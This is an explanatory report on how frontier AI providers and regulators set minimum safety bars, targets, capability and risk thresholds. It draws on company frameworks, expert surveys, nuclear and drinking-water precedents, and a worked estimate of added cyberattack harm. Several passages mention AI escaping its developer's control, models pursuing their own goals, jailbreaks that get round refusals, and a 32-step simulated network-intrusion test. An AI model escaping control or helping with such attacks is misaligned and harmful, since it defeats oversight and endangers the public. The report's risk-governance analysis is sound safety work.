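# Minimum Safety Bars and Achievable Targets for Frontier AI Systems

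## Minimum bars, targets and triggers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write software, answer questions in chemistry and biology, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. Some of those abilities could also help someone break into a company's network or make a weapon. Providers, the companies that develop these models and make them available, therefore test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards. A provider may train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and protect the files that contain it from theft. Minimum bars and targets concern how good those safeguards have to be before anyone uses the model.

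A minimum bar is the lowest acceptable level of safety performance. If a system falls below it, the provider must fix the system, restrict its use or withhold it. A target is a higher level that the provider aims for and reports on. Missing a target does not by itself stop a release.

Most published thresholds for frontier AI go back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), sixteen companies promised there to publish frameworks explaining when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below their thresholds. A few had already started in late 2023. METR, a non-profit that studies frontier model safety, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve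 companies had published a policy by December 2025 and that nine of these policies contained capability thresholds.

### Stating a bar and a target

Suppose, as an invented example, that a provider wants its chat model to refuse requests for help with making chemical weapons. "The model reliably refuses dangerous requests" is no use as a bar, since nobody could ever show that a model had failed it. A usable statement has five parts:

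| | Minimum bar | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of dangerous requests that the model refuses | The same |
| Test | 1,000 requests written by chemists, half of them disguised as homework or fiction, in the hands of an outside tester | The same |
| Level | At least 98% | At least 99.5% |
| Date | Before public release, and again for every new version | By 30 June next year |
| Consequence of falling short | The provider fixes, restricts or withholds the model | The provider publishes the result and explains the gap; the release goes ahead |

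At the bar, 20 of the 1,000 requests get an answer. At the target, five do.

If any one of these parts is missing, the others lose most of their value. Without a named test, a provider could choose plainly worded requests and report a 99% refusal rate, even if the same model complies with one in five disguised requests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) says that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. It proposes a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it, while leaving every company free to set itself a stricter standard.

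The consequence of missing a bar is the part companies most often leave vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, read twelve companies' frameworks and found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. This wording allows a provider to miss its bar and do nothing without breaking its commitments.

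Whether the level has to be a number is less settled. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts. The statement that thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers had the largest share of experts who neither agreed nor disagreed (32.2%). A bar can probably do without a number if it names a condition that somebody can check, for instance that an outside auditor has confirmed which staff can copy the model's files.

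### When a model becomes too able

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a model crosses by doing well, for example by solving hard hacking exercises or guiding a beginner through laboratory work. Unlike on the refusal test, where a low score is bad, a high score here is the cause for concern. Once a model crosses the threshold, the provider has to add safeguards and show that they are good enough, but the crossing does not count as a failure by the model.

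OpenAI's framework, as *Common Elements* quotes it, has a fairly concrete trigger. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI then does not deploy the model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, but this bar does not specify an acceptable level of risk. At a further level, "Critical", OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

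The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keeps the two apart by name. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) the trigger is an "enabling capability threshold", and the bar that applies afterwards is an "acceptable development or deployment threshold". Usage elsewhere is messier. Schuett and colleagues warn that some practitioners mean by "capability threshold" the ability plus the safeguards that go with it, and others the ability alone. The narrow meaning is the better one to adopt. Under the wide one, a report that a company has "met the threshold" could be news of a dangerous model or of a good safeguard. (A red line, another term in the survey, is an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.)

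A risk threshold is a limit on harm itself, stated as a likelihood and a severity. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of accepting no more than a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. There is a good case for starting from such limits, since harm is what people ultimately care about, but no one can measure a yearly chance of damage by running a model through a test. Google DeepMind words its threshold for cyberattacks in terms of additional expected harm, while OpenAI uses a capability threshold, worded in terms of what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore count as "High" at OpenAI and not yet trigger Google DeepMind's threshold.

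Lawmakers have also used compute thresholds, which are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists thresholds of 10^25 operations for a presumption of systemic risk under the EU AI Act and 10^26 for reporting under US Executive Order 14110. Training compute is easy to count but a poor guide to danger, because a small model can have harmful abilities and a large one can be benign. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) accepts it only as an initial filter.

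### Joining the danger to the safeguard

A trigger and a bar are of little use apart, and Campos and colleagues link them with two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works, for example by the share of jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) that it withstands. The two are paired so that if the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must reach a certain level too. The first level is the trigger, usually a capability threshold, and the second is the minimum bar for the safeguard.

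Their fictional example uses Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. If a model scores 60% on it, the provider must protect the model's files at security level 3, on a scale of how hard they are to steal, so that the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage stays below 1%. Any two of the three quantities involved (the danger score, the quality of the safeguard and the tolerated risk) determine the third.

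Some invented figures make the relationship easier to see. Say a provider tolerates a 1% chance per year of some disaster, and that its model, with no safeguards at all, would bring a 10% chance. The safeguards then have to remove nine tenths of the risk. In general,

required reduction = 1 − (tolerated chance ÷ chance without safeguards).

If the next model is more able and the unprotected chance doubles to 20%, the required reduction is 95%. At 40% it is 97.5%. Each time the danger doubles, the safeguard may let through only half as much as before. (The sum treats a safeguard as a sieve that catches a fixed share of the danger. A patient attacker who tries again after every refusal would do better than that.)

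Suppose the provider can't get its safeguards past 90%. The second model then leaves a 2% chance, twice what the provider tolerates, and under the rule in Campos and colleagues, the provider must pause development until the controls are good enough. They think this is the usual situation, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks. The quality of those safeguards therefore tends to be fixed, and the provider can vary only the model's ability.

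All this arithmetic depends on a reliable link between test scores and the probability of harm, and Campos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that establishing one remains difficult. The 60% and the level 3 illustrate the form of a rule and should not be used as actual values.

The pairing clears up an oddity in the refusal example. A very weak model might answer every request about chemical weapons but get the chemistry wrong each time, so it would score zero on the refusal test while helping no one. Under an if-then rule, the 98% bar would not yet apply to this model because its danger score is too low to trigger the requirement.

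### Where a level comes from

Why 98%, though, and not 95% or 99.99%? One way to settle it is to start from harm: decide how much is tolerable, then work out what refusal rate keeps the harm below that. The other is to start from practice, and look at what other providers achieve, much as a hospital might measure itself against the best hospitals. (A company can also simply choose goals for itself, as Anthropic has done, and those may draw on either.)

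Stelling and colleagues applied the second method to documents rather than models. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields like aviation and nuclear power. The best framework, Anthropic's, got 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would get 54%, which they call the peer ceiling. That score seems achievable, since at least one company already follows each of the practices behind it, but it doesn't show whether 54% would be enough. Judging that requires a statement of how much risk is tolerable, which is among the weakest parts of the frameworks, with all twelve companies scoring below 25% on it.

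US drinking water rules are a useful comparison because they set the bar and the target for the same contaminant on different grounds. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first sets a health goal, the level at which no known or anticipated harm to health would occur, with a margin of safety. It considers only public health in choosing this level. For a chemical that may cause cancer and has no known safe dose, the goal is zero. The goal is not enforceable, and some water systems could not meet it with any technology they have. EPA then sets an enforceable limit as close to the goal as is feasible, considering cost and how treatment performs in the field as well as in the laboratory.

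In the table in EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations*, the gap between the goal and the limit varies by contaminant. The goal is zero for both arsenic and benzene, but the limits are 0.010 and 0.005 milligrams per litre respectively. For nitrate, the goal and the limit are both 10, so the health goal is also feasible. When there is no reliable and affordable way to measure a contaminant at the levels that matter, EPA requires a treatment instead of setting a limit. Similarly, Campos and colleagues accept a security level as the bar for AI when no continuous measure of protection against theft is available.

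For drinking water, the target is based on harm and the bar on what is feasible. There is a strong reason to let feasibility set the bar there, since a town can't shut off its water until the arsenic reaches zero. But an AI provider can hold back a model. If the best available safeguards still leave an intolerable risk, a bar set "as close as feasible" to the target would allow the model, whereas a bar based on harm would stop it, as the companies promised to do in Seoul. For severe AI risks, the bar ought to be based on harm, and current practice is a better source for targets.

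### Two hard cases

Suppose three rival models refuse 90%, 93% and 95% of the 1,000 requests, and a new one refuses 97%. The new model is the safest on the market, but it still fails the minimum bar because it answers 30 requests for help with a chemical weapon. Those answers are just as dangerous even though the rivals gave more of them.

Companies have written rules for situations close to this. According to the Frontier Model Forum's mid-2025 account, OpenAI could lower its safeguard requirements if a competitor released a similarly capable system without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI confirmed the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledged it publicly and remained more protective than the competitor. Anthropic had a comparable clause and promised to remain more conservative than the other developer. Of these conditions, only OpenAI's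 condition about overall risk concerns harm, since a developer can be more protective than a competitor and still release a dangerous model.

Such clauses have some merit. If a dangerous model is already available to everyone, withholding a slightly safer one may prevent very little harm. On this view, the marginal risk matters, meaning the risk that the new model adds. But the Forum itself warns of "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk and the total grows large. Being safer than rivals is fair evidence of progress towards a target, but it can't replace meeting the minimum bar.

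In the opposite case, a model refuses 98.9% of the requests on 30 June. It misses its 99.5% target but clears the bar, so it stays on the market while the provider publishes and explains the shortfall. A town whose water contains 0.008 milligrams of arsenic per litre is in the same position, above the health goal but within the legal limit. If missing a target stopped a release, the target would be a second, higher bar, and providers would learn to set targets they were certain to hit.

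The judgment that that model is safe enough depends heavily on the 98% bar. If somebody chose the figure because most models could meet it, meeting it shows little about harm. The judgment also applies only to the current version of the model. Suppose the next version refuses just as often but has much more chemistry knowledge, enough to cross a capability threshold, and the paired rule then requires a 99.5% refusal rate. The 98.9% rate that was good enough in June is now too low, and the provider has to improve the safeguard or withhold the new version.

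## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides

To base a minimum bar on harm, someone must first decide how much harm is tolerable, for example whether a company should accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster each year or one in a million. At present, the people who decide this are mostly those who would profit from releasing the system, and many of them have not written down what level of risk they accept.

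### The case for stating limits as risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that companies should write it down as a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Laid out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People care about harm, meaning how likely it is and how bad it would be. A model's abilities matter because they can lead to harm.
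2. Anyone who sets a capability threshold has therefore already judged how much risk is too much, even without saying so.
3. It is better to make that judgment openly, as a likelihood and a severity, because other people can then examine it.
4. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough for the estimates to decide releases. Abilities are easier to test.
5. Companies should therefore set limits on risk, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release.

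The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A company might promise extra safeguards once its model can guide a beginner through four of the five steps in making a pathogen. If the company had thought a three-step model too dangerous without those safeguards, it would have set the threshold at three. By choosing four, it has accepted whatever risk a three-step model brings, and it may have no idea how large that risk is. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that a company with no stated risk tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it picks, and that outsiders then find this tolerance hard to challenge.

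A written limit would also expose inconsistencies between a company's thresholds. Its cyber threshold might leave a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a disaster that kills 500 people, while its biology threshold leaves a 1 in 20 chance of one just as deadly. Nobody would notice this from the thresholds alone, since one concerns hacking exercises and the other laboratory work.

The main objection is that no one knows these chances. Such disasters are rare or have never happened, so there is no record of accidents to count. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, warns that estimates for such events rest on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. If one expert says 1 in 100, another says 1 in 100,000 and the limit is 1 in 1,000, the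 estimates don't show whether the risk is within the limit.

Koessler and colleagues accept this, so they give risk limits an indirect role for now and would make it more direct only if estimates improve. This is a good reply, though a limited one. Whoever picks "four steps out of five" is also guessing at the same unknown risk, without stating the guess. And a rough estimate is sometimes enough. If the experts' estimates range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, they are all above a limit of 1 in 1,000, so the company can conclude that the risk is too high.

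The reply does less to address dishonest estimates. In the expert survey by Schuett and colleagues, respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Agreement that companies may play down risks to stay within their thresholds averaged 1.44, while agreement that exceeding a risk threshold should strictly forbid deployment averaged exactly 0. Respondents also favored using risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions (1.22) over using them to set capability thresholds (0.56), which is the use Koessler and colleagues put first. Private-sector respondents averaged −0.08 on setting capability thresholds this way, compared with 0.70 for everyone else.

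### When a rival has already released an equally dangerous model

Whoever sets a limit on risk also has to specify what the risk is compared with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes absolute risk, which is the total amount, from marginal risk, which is the part that a model adds. Marginal risk depends on a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change whether the risk is judged acceptable.

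In a hypothetical case, the chance of a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage was 1% a year before capable AI models existed. One developer then releases a model with weak safeguards, and the chance rises to 3%. If a second developer releases an equally capable and poorly protected model, the chance rises only to 3.2%, because nearly everyone who would misuse it can already misuse the first.

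| What the newcomer measures | Result | Limit (invented) | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk after release | 3.2% a year | 2% a year | No |
| Increase over a world without such models, counting the newcomer's model alone | 2 points | 1 point | No |
| Increase over today's world, with the rival's model in it | 0.2 points | 1 point | Yes |

The case for the bottom row is that total risk was already over its limit and would stay at 3% without the newcomer's release. Refusing the release would prevent a 0.2-percentage-point increase but deny people any benefits from the model.

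Several groups favour marginal risk in some form. Koessler and colleagues think it is usually the better measure when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. For a danger that only AI creates, such as a system escaping its developer's control, there is no earlier risk to subtract. Koessler and colleagues insist on stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The Frontier Model Forum considers safety frameworks especially valuable when a model adds heightened marginal risk rather than just replacing existing tools that are similarly effective. For models whose weights anyone can download, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends standard evaluations when a release matches the best closed models and lighter measures when it falls well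 short of them.

GovAI calls marginal risk a sensible approach in general and says it is easier to measure. But it also reports that some companies now measure marginal risk against their competitors' models, as in the OpenAI and Anthropic clauses in the last section. Stelling and colleagues find a milder version in Meta's framework, under which development stops only if a model would "uniquely enable" a disaster scenario. A model that only matches a competitor's would seem to pass.

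This reasoning becomes a problem when everyone uses it. If ten newcomers follow the rival and each adds 0.2 points, each stays within the 1-point limit, but together they raise the yearly chance from 3% to 5%. This is the "risk creep" from the last section, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that it may go undetected. The paper notes that mature safety-critical industries mostly compare the risk that remains after safeguards with a stable baseline. Koessler and colleagues see a further danger if companies may count the models they expect from competitors in their baseline. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it assumes that the others will.

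The forum post *marginal risk is bs* notes that there are only three to ten frontier developers, depending on who counts as one, so one developer's share of the risk should naively be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If five companies together create a 10% chance of catastrophe each year, an equal share is 2%, which is still enormous. The post also argues that developers should be coordinating to avoid unacceptable risks, and that marginal reasoning makes going ahead look normal.

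How much risk a marginal-risk standard allows depends largely on whether its baseline moves. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" one that includes the riskiest models already available. Its review of company policies found that developers do not consistently say which one they use. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. A company that instead compares each model with its own previous one could add a little risk with every version and never exceed its limit.

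For a minimum bar, a fixed and dated baseline seems the better choice, with the post-AI figure published next to it. The newcomer's 0.2 points are informative, but that figure can become outdated. If the rival's model runs on the rival's own computers, the rival can repair or withdraw it, and the newcomer's model would then be keeping the risk at 3%. The marginal argument is stronger when the rival has published its model's weights, because nobody can recall them. Even then, the post-AI baseline can mislead. The open-weight framework gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. If such a model remains vulnerable to jailbreaks, better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and further training by users can weaken its protections after release.

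### Borrowing a number from other industries

Other industries set risk limits long ago, often after a disaster. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares nuclear power, aviation, medicines and food. In all four, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and companies must then show that they meet it. The paper's figures are below, with some arithmetic added to show what each would mean in practice.

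| Activity | Limit | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| US reactors: damage to the core | Below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | With 100 reactors at the limit, one accident a century |
| US reactors: large radioactive release | Below 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor per year | With 100 reactors, one release in 10,000 years |
| French reactors: reactor failure | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year | With 100 reactors, one failure in 1,000 years |
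| US aircraft: critical system failure | Below 1 in a billion flight hours | With 50 million flight hours a year, one failure in 20 years |
| Medicines | No general figure | Benefits to patients must outweigh the risks |

In the last section's fictional AI example, the acceptable risk was a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. That chance is 100 times the US limit for core damage and 10,000 times the limit for a large release. The harms are different, and a large radioactive release could cost far more than $500 million. But anyone proposing a 1% annual limit for an AI disaster on the scale of a nuclear accident would have to explain why the limit for AI should be so much higher.

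What a risk limit applies to matters as much as its size. A nuclear limit applies to each reactor, and every reactor needs a licence, so a regulator can count them and work out the total national risk. An AI limit could apply to a model, a company or the whole industry. If ten companies each run an independent 1% chance of disaster per year, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. A low limit for each company can therefore expose the public to a much higher total risk that no one chose. To keep the total risk fixed, each company's limit has to fall as the number of companies grows.

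Nuclear engineers can calculate a figure such as 1 in 10,000 from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. The risk from an AI model is harder to calculate this way because it depends partly on what attackers decide to do, and attackers adapt. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts mildly supported basing AI risk thresholds on those of other industries (0.61) and also mildly agreed that such thresholds don't carry over (0.82). Both answers are reasonable, because the nuclear figures show roughly how much risk societies have accepted from a technology that can harm bystanders, but they don't provide a way to check whether an AI model meets that level.

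The UK relies less on fixed numbers. Its nuclear operators must show that they have reduced risks until the cost of any further reduction would be out of proportion to the added safety. For AI, experts supported using this rule as a middle band (0.90), between risks that are never acceptable and risks too small to need more work. On its own, the rule would have the same weakness for AI as feasibility-based limits have for drinking water.

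Medicines are the poorest comparison for AI, because the patient who takes a risky drug is also the person it might cure. With an AI model, the benefits go to users and shareholders, while the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the model. Medicines regulators weigh benefit against risk case by case, and in Denmark they keep revising the balance as reports of side effects come in. That continued monitoring would suit AI well.

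### Asking experts and the public

If no existing number fits, one could ask people. Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts between mid-September and mid-October 2024. They invited 379 people: 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. 166 took part and 116 finished. The sample was fairly evenly spread across academia, government, business and civil society, though nearly half of those who gave a country lived in the United States or the United Kingdom.

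Respondents gave almost equal support to three methods of justifying a risk threshold: expert opinion (0.63), precedents from other industries (0.61) and weighing costs against benefits (0.59). They were neutral about basing a threshold on the risks that people already accept in daily life, such as driving (−0.02). None of the methods got more than mild support, so the survey gives little help in choosing among them.

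The answers on who should decide were much clearer. Having AI companies alone set thresholds averaged −1.43, the lowest score of all 98 statements. Having companies set them now and governments later scored −1.03, and having governments alone set them scored −0.42. Respondents wanted a panel that includes governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They also agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54).

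The results call for some caution because the participants were already engaged with AI policy, and the authors concede that a long list of statements about thresholds may have suggested that thresholds are desirable. Schuett also co-wrote the paper arguing for risk thresholds. More importantly, none of the 13 questions asked how much risk is acceptable, so the results don't give companies an equivalent of 1 in 10,000.

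The accompanying public consultation does not supply it either. Anyone could comment on the OECD's website, but only 45 people did, and three of them had also taken the expert survey. Because the respondents were interested people who chose to comment, their views are not a reliable guide to those of the public at large. A sound poll would take a random sample of people, describe a specific harm, offer several different odds of it happening, and ask which they would accept and in return for what benefit. The experts were only moderately keen on public input (0.66), and some said that the public lacks the technical knowledge. This is a weak reason for leaving people out, because they can have a view on a 1 in 100 chance of an epidemic without understanding how a model works.

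Raman and colleagues instead wrote recommendations, following a roundtable in November 2024 and an online workshop that December. They advise companies and governments to leave a margin of safety for errors in the estimates, to weigh the likelihood of each outcome against its severity, and to judge whether an increase in risk is "minimal" or "substantial" relative to a suitable base case. They prefer setting "good, not perfect" thresholds soon to waiting for better data, and they recommend erring on the side of safety when in doubt.

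The paper also covers more kinds of risk than most companies do. Its first draft dealt with malicious use of dangerous abilities. The final version adds large-scale discrimination, economic disruption and the slow effects of AI in important services, because a narrow focus on spectacular misuse can push aside harm that is already happening. This breadth makes the paper less precise. Its definition of intolerable risk includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", and it is hard to see how anyone would assign a yearly probability to that, or agree on who finds it unwelcome. The paper recommends thresholds for some outcomes but states that it does not explicitly draw red lines. It is more useful as a guide to running the discussion than as a source for a number for acceptable risk.

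### Who sets the limit today

According to Raman and colleagues, 27 countries and the EU announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024 that they would define thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A month after that summit, METR (2025) noted that there was still no consensus, or even a clear framework, for deciding what level of risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, found that company frameworks differ in how they define risk tiers, where they set thresholds and how large a buffer they keep below them.

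The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has providers write their own acceptance criteria in advance. Under a December 2024 draft, which Raman and colleagues quote, providers were to describe the conditions under which they would stop developing or deploying a model because its safeguards were insufficient. Providers that sign the Code must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. A company that must name its limit before testing can't quietly fit the limit to the result. But the company still chooses the limit, so one provider could accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a given disaster and another a 1 in 50 chance, and both could meet their own criteria.

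California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define catastrophic risk using a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The laws identify the events that companies must plan for but do not set an acceptable probability for them. A developer that tolerates a 1 in 20 chance of such an event per year and one that tolerates a 1 in 100,000 chance are both dealing with "catastrophic risk" as the laws define it.

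Some companies have published figures of the same sort. Stelling and colleagues quote those of OpenAI and xAI:

| Source | Harm to people | Economic damage | Acceptable chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Not stated |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |

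The dollar figures differ by a factor of a hundred or more. An attack that caused $5 billion in damage and killed no one would be catastrophic under the two state laws but fall far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The last column is empty in every row, and without those values none of these figures can serve as a risk threshold.

The US government's criteria under Executive Order 14409 are secret. This may be justified, since a detailed list of dangerous abilities could help an attacker. But it also means outsiders cannot tell how much risk the government accepts, or whether it holds every company to the same level. A government could publish the chance of a disaster it tolerates and still keep the tests confidential.

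Other proposals focus more on the institution than on the level of risk. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded by the industry. Companies have much of the technical knowledge such a body would need, and Behrens and Özcan describe a comparable arrangement in aviation, a safety audit run by the airlines' trade association. But that audit supplements government inspections and legally binding standards. An industry-funded body that also chose the acceptable level of risk would have the conflict of interest that worried the survey's experts. It would be better suited to working out how to measure a limit set by someone else. Australia announced mandatory protections on 10 November 2026 without stating any thresholds.

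Governments increasingly require companies to set a risk limit, but the companies still mostly choose what it is. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should eventually make that choice, because they have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk the public should bear. The mixed panel preferred in the survey is compatible with this if the panel advises and a regulator makes the final decision. Either arrangement would be closer to nuclear power, where the regulator defines how safe a plant must be and the operator has to prove that its plant meets that standard.

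### What the companies have written down

Companies largely decide how much risk is acceptable, so their frameworks should contain the numbers. Stelling and colleagues looked for these numbers when they scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Each criterion has a checklist and a scale on which 10% means that a framework barely addresses the point, 50% that it covers the point moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% that it could hardly do better. Firm promises score higher than vague ones. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored the governance criteria, and two more checked all the results for consistency.

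Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Nearly all the others scored below 10%. Companies do reasonably well at naming the outcomes they want to avoid. Meta scored 75% on that criterion for listing catastrophic outcomes in each area of risk, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. But no company combines a severity with a probability, and the best score for doing so was 10%. No company describes how it sets its tolerance, and almost none mentions seeking outside or public input. Google DeepMind explicitly declines to set acceptance criteria for the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own, because it considers its thresholds in that area exploratory.

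No framework sets a measurable requirement for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. None shows convincingly that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within the company's tolerance, which companies can't do because they haven't stated what that tolerance is.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that methods for analysing and evaluating risk may not exist yet, which could explain why the peer ceiling from the last section is only 39% in that area. The ceiling is 75% for governance, where banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago how to run risk committees and audits. Missing methods are a fair excuse for weak measurement, since proving that a model stays below 1 chance in 1,000 may well need new science. But a company can decide that 1 in 1,000 is the most it would accept, and write that down, before those methods exist.

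The scores have limits. They assess what companies publish, not what they do, so a careful company that publishes little does badly. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write the framework that came third overall, from the Emirati company G42. The criteria also reward a company for stating a risk tolerance, however lax, so a company that accepted a 50% yearly chance of catastrophe could score well for clarity.

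Even a lax figure would give outsiders something to hold a company to. xAI's draft framework, for example, contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework, published that August, no longer contained them. Stelling and colleagues could spot the change because the draft had put the thresholds in writing.

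## From acceptable harm to a testable threshold

Suppose a government decides that no AI model may add more than $1 billion a year to the damage from cyberattacks. A company with a new model still can't tell whether it complies, because tests give results like "took over the practice network in 6 of 10 attempts" rather than a dollar figure. To turn that result into a dollar figure, somebody has to estimate how many people would misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much each success would cost.

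Anterola and colleagues tried this in July 2026 for cyberattacks and biological weapons. For models that speed up AI research, they used the pace of progress instead of harm. They acknowledge that most of their cyber inputs are guesses, and they did not produce a number for biology. The method is still worth following closely because anyone can redo it by hand and see which guesses matter.

### One pathway by hand

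The calculation starts from a list of attack pathways, meaning distinct kinds of attack with their own typical attackers and victims. For each pathway, the expected harm in a year is

E = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. Anterola and colleagues estimate this for a world with the AI model, subtract the harm in a world without it, and add up the differences over all pathways:

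ΔE = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

The subscript 1 marks the world with the model and 0 the world without it. Σ means "sum over all pathways", so ΔE is the total harm that the model adds. The last step adjusts for who can use the model:

ΔE under a release condition = s × ΔE with public access

Here s is the exposure scalar. It is 1 for public access, meaning an online service open to anyone, and lower for restricted access. It is above 1 for downloadable weights, because users can copy the model freely and remove its safeguards.

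Take ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock up a firm's files and demand payment. The paper's inputs for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, are these:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Attempts a year without the model (N₀) | 50,000 |
| Chance that one of these succeeds (P₀) | 50% |
| Harm per success (h, the same in both worlds) | $4 million |
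| Extra attempts because of the model | 10% of N₀ |
| Chance that an extra attempt succeeds | 60% |

Without the model, 25,000 attacks on this pathway succeed and cost $100 billion a year. With it, attackers make 5,000 more attempts, of which 3,000 succeed, adding $12 billion in losses for a total of $112 billion. If only vetted customers can use the model, the paper multiplies the added harm from this kind of attacker by 0.009, which reduces it to $108 million. If the weights are downloadable, the multiplier is 2 and the added harm rises to $24 billion.

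This calculation assumes that the criminals behind the 50,000 existing attempts don't use the new model and still succeed half the time. If they used it too and also succeeded 60% of the time, total losses with the model would be 55,000 × 0.60 × $4 million, or $132 billion. The model would then add $32 billion in losses on this pathway instead of $12 billion.

### The cyber estimate

Anterola and colleagues use $500 billion a year as their baseline for the current worldwide damage from cyberattacks. They take the figure from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), who surveyed 27 earlier estimates and combined a survey of British businesses and a survey of American individuals, both scaled up to the world, with global spending on cybersecurity. The 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total includes direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence,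 but leaves out stolen trade secrets and damaged reputations. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which the paper treats as a lower bound.

The authors divided the $500 billion among ten pathways and then estimated what a model as able as Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. Grouped by the skill of the attacker, the results are:

| Kind of attack | Harm a year without AI | Added by the model |
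|---|---|---|
| Phishing, common malware, email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large firms | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Attacks through unknown software flaws or through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
| Attacks on infrastructure or on a whole nation | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

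Almost three quarters of the added harm comes from ordinary crime at high volume. Phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords, accounts for $19.2 billion. That figure assumes 20% more attempts, of which 12% succeed and cause $10,000 of harm each. No measurement supports the 20%. The ten baseline figures were also chosen to sum to $500 billion, so raising one requires lowering another.

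The $67.9 billion estimate also depends on the assumption about existing attackers. If they reached the same success rates as the newcomers on the six pathways in the top two rows, the model would add more than $95 billion to that figure.

### A practice network with 32 steps

The 60% success rate in the ransomware example comes from The Last Ones, a test that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to measure how well a model can carry out a long cyberattack. The model has to steal data from a protected internal database in a simulated company network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and involves exploring the network, exploiting weak points, stealing credentials and moving between machines.

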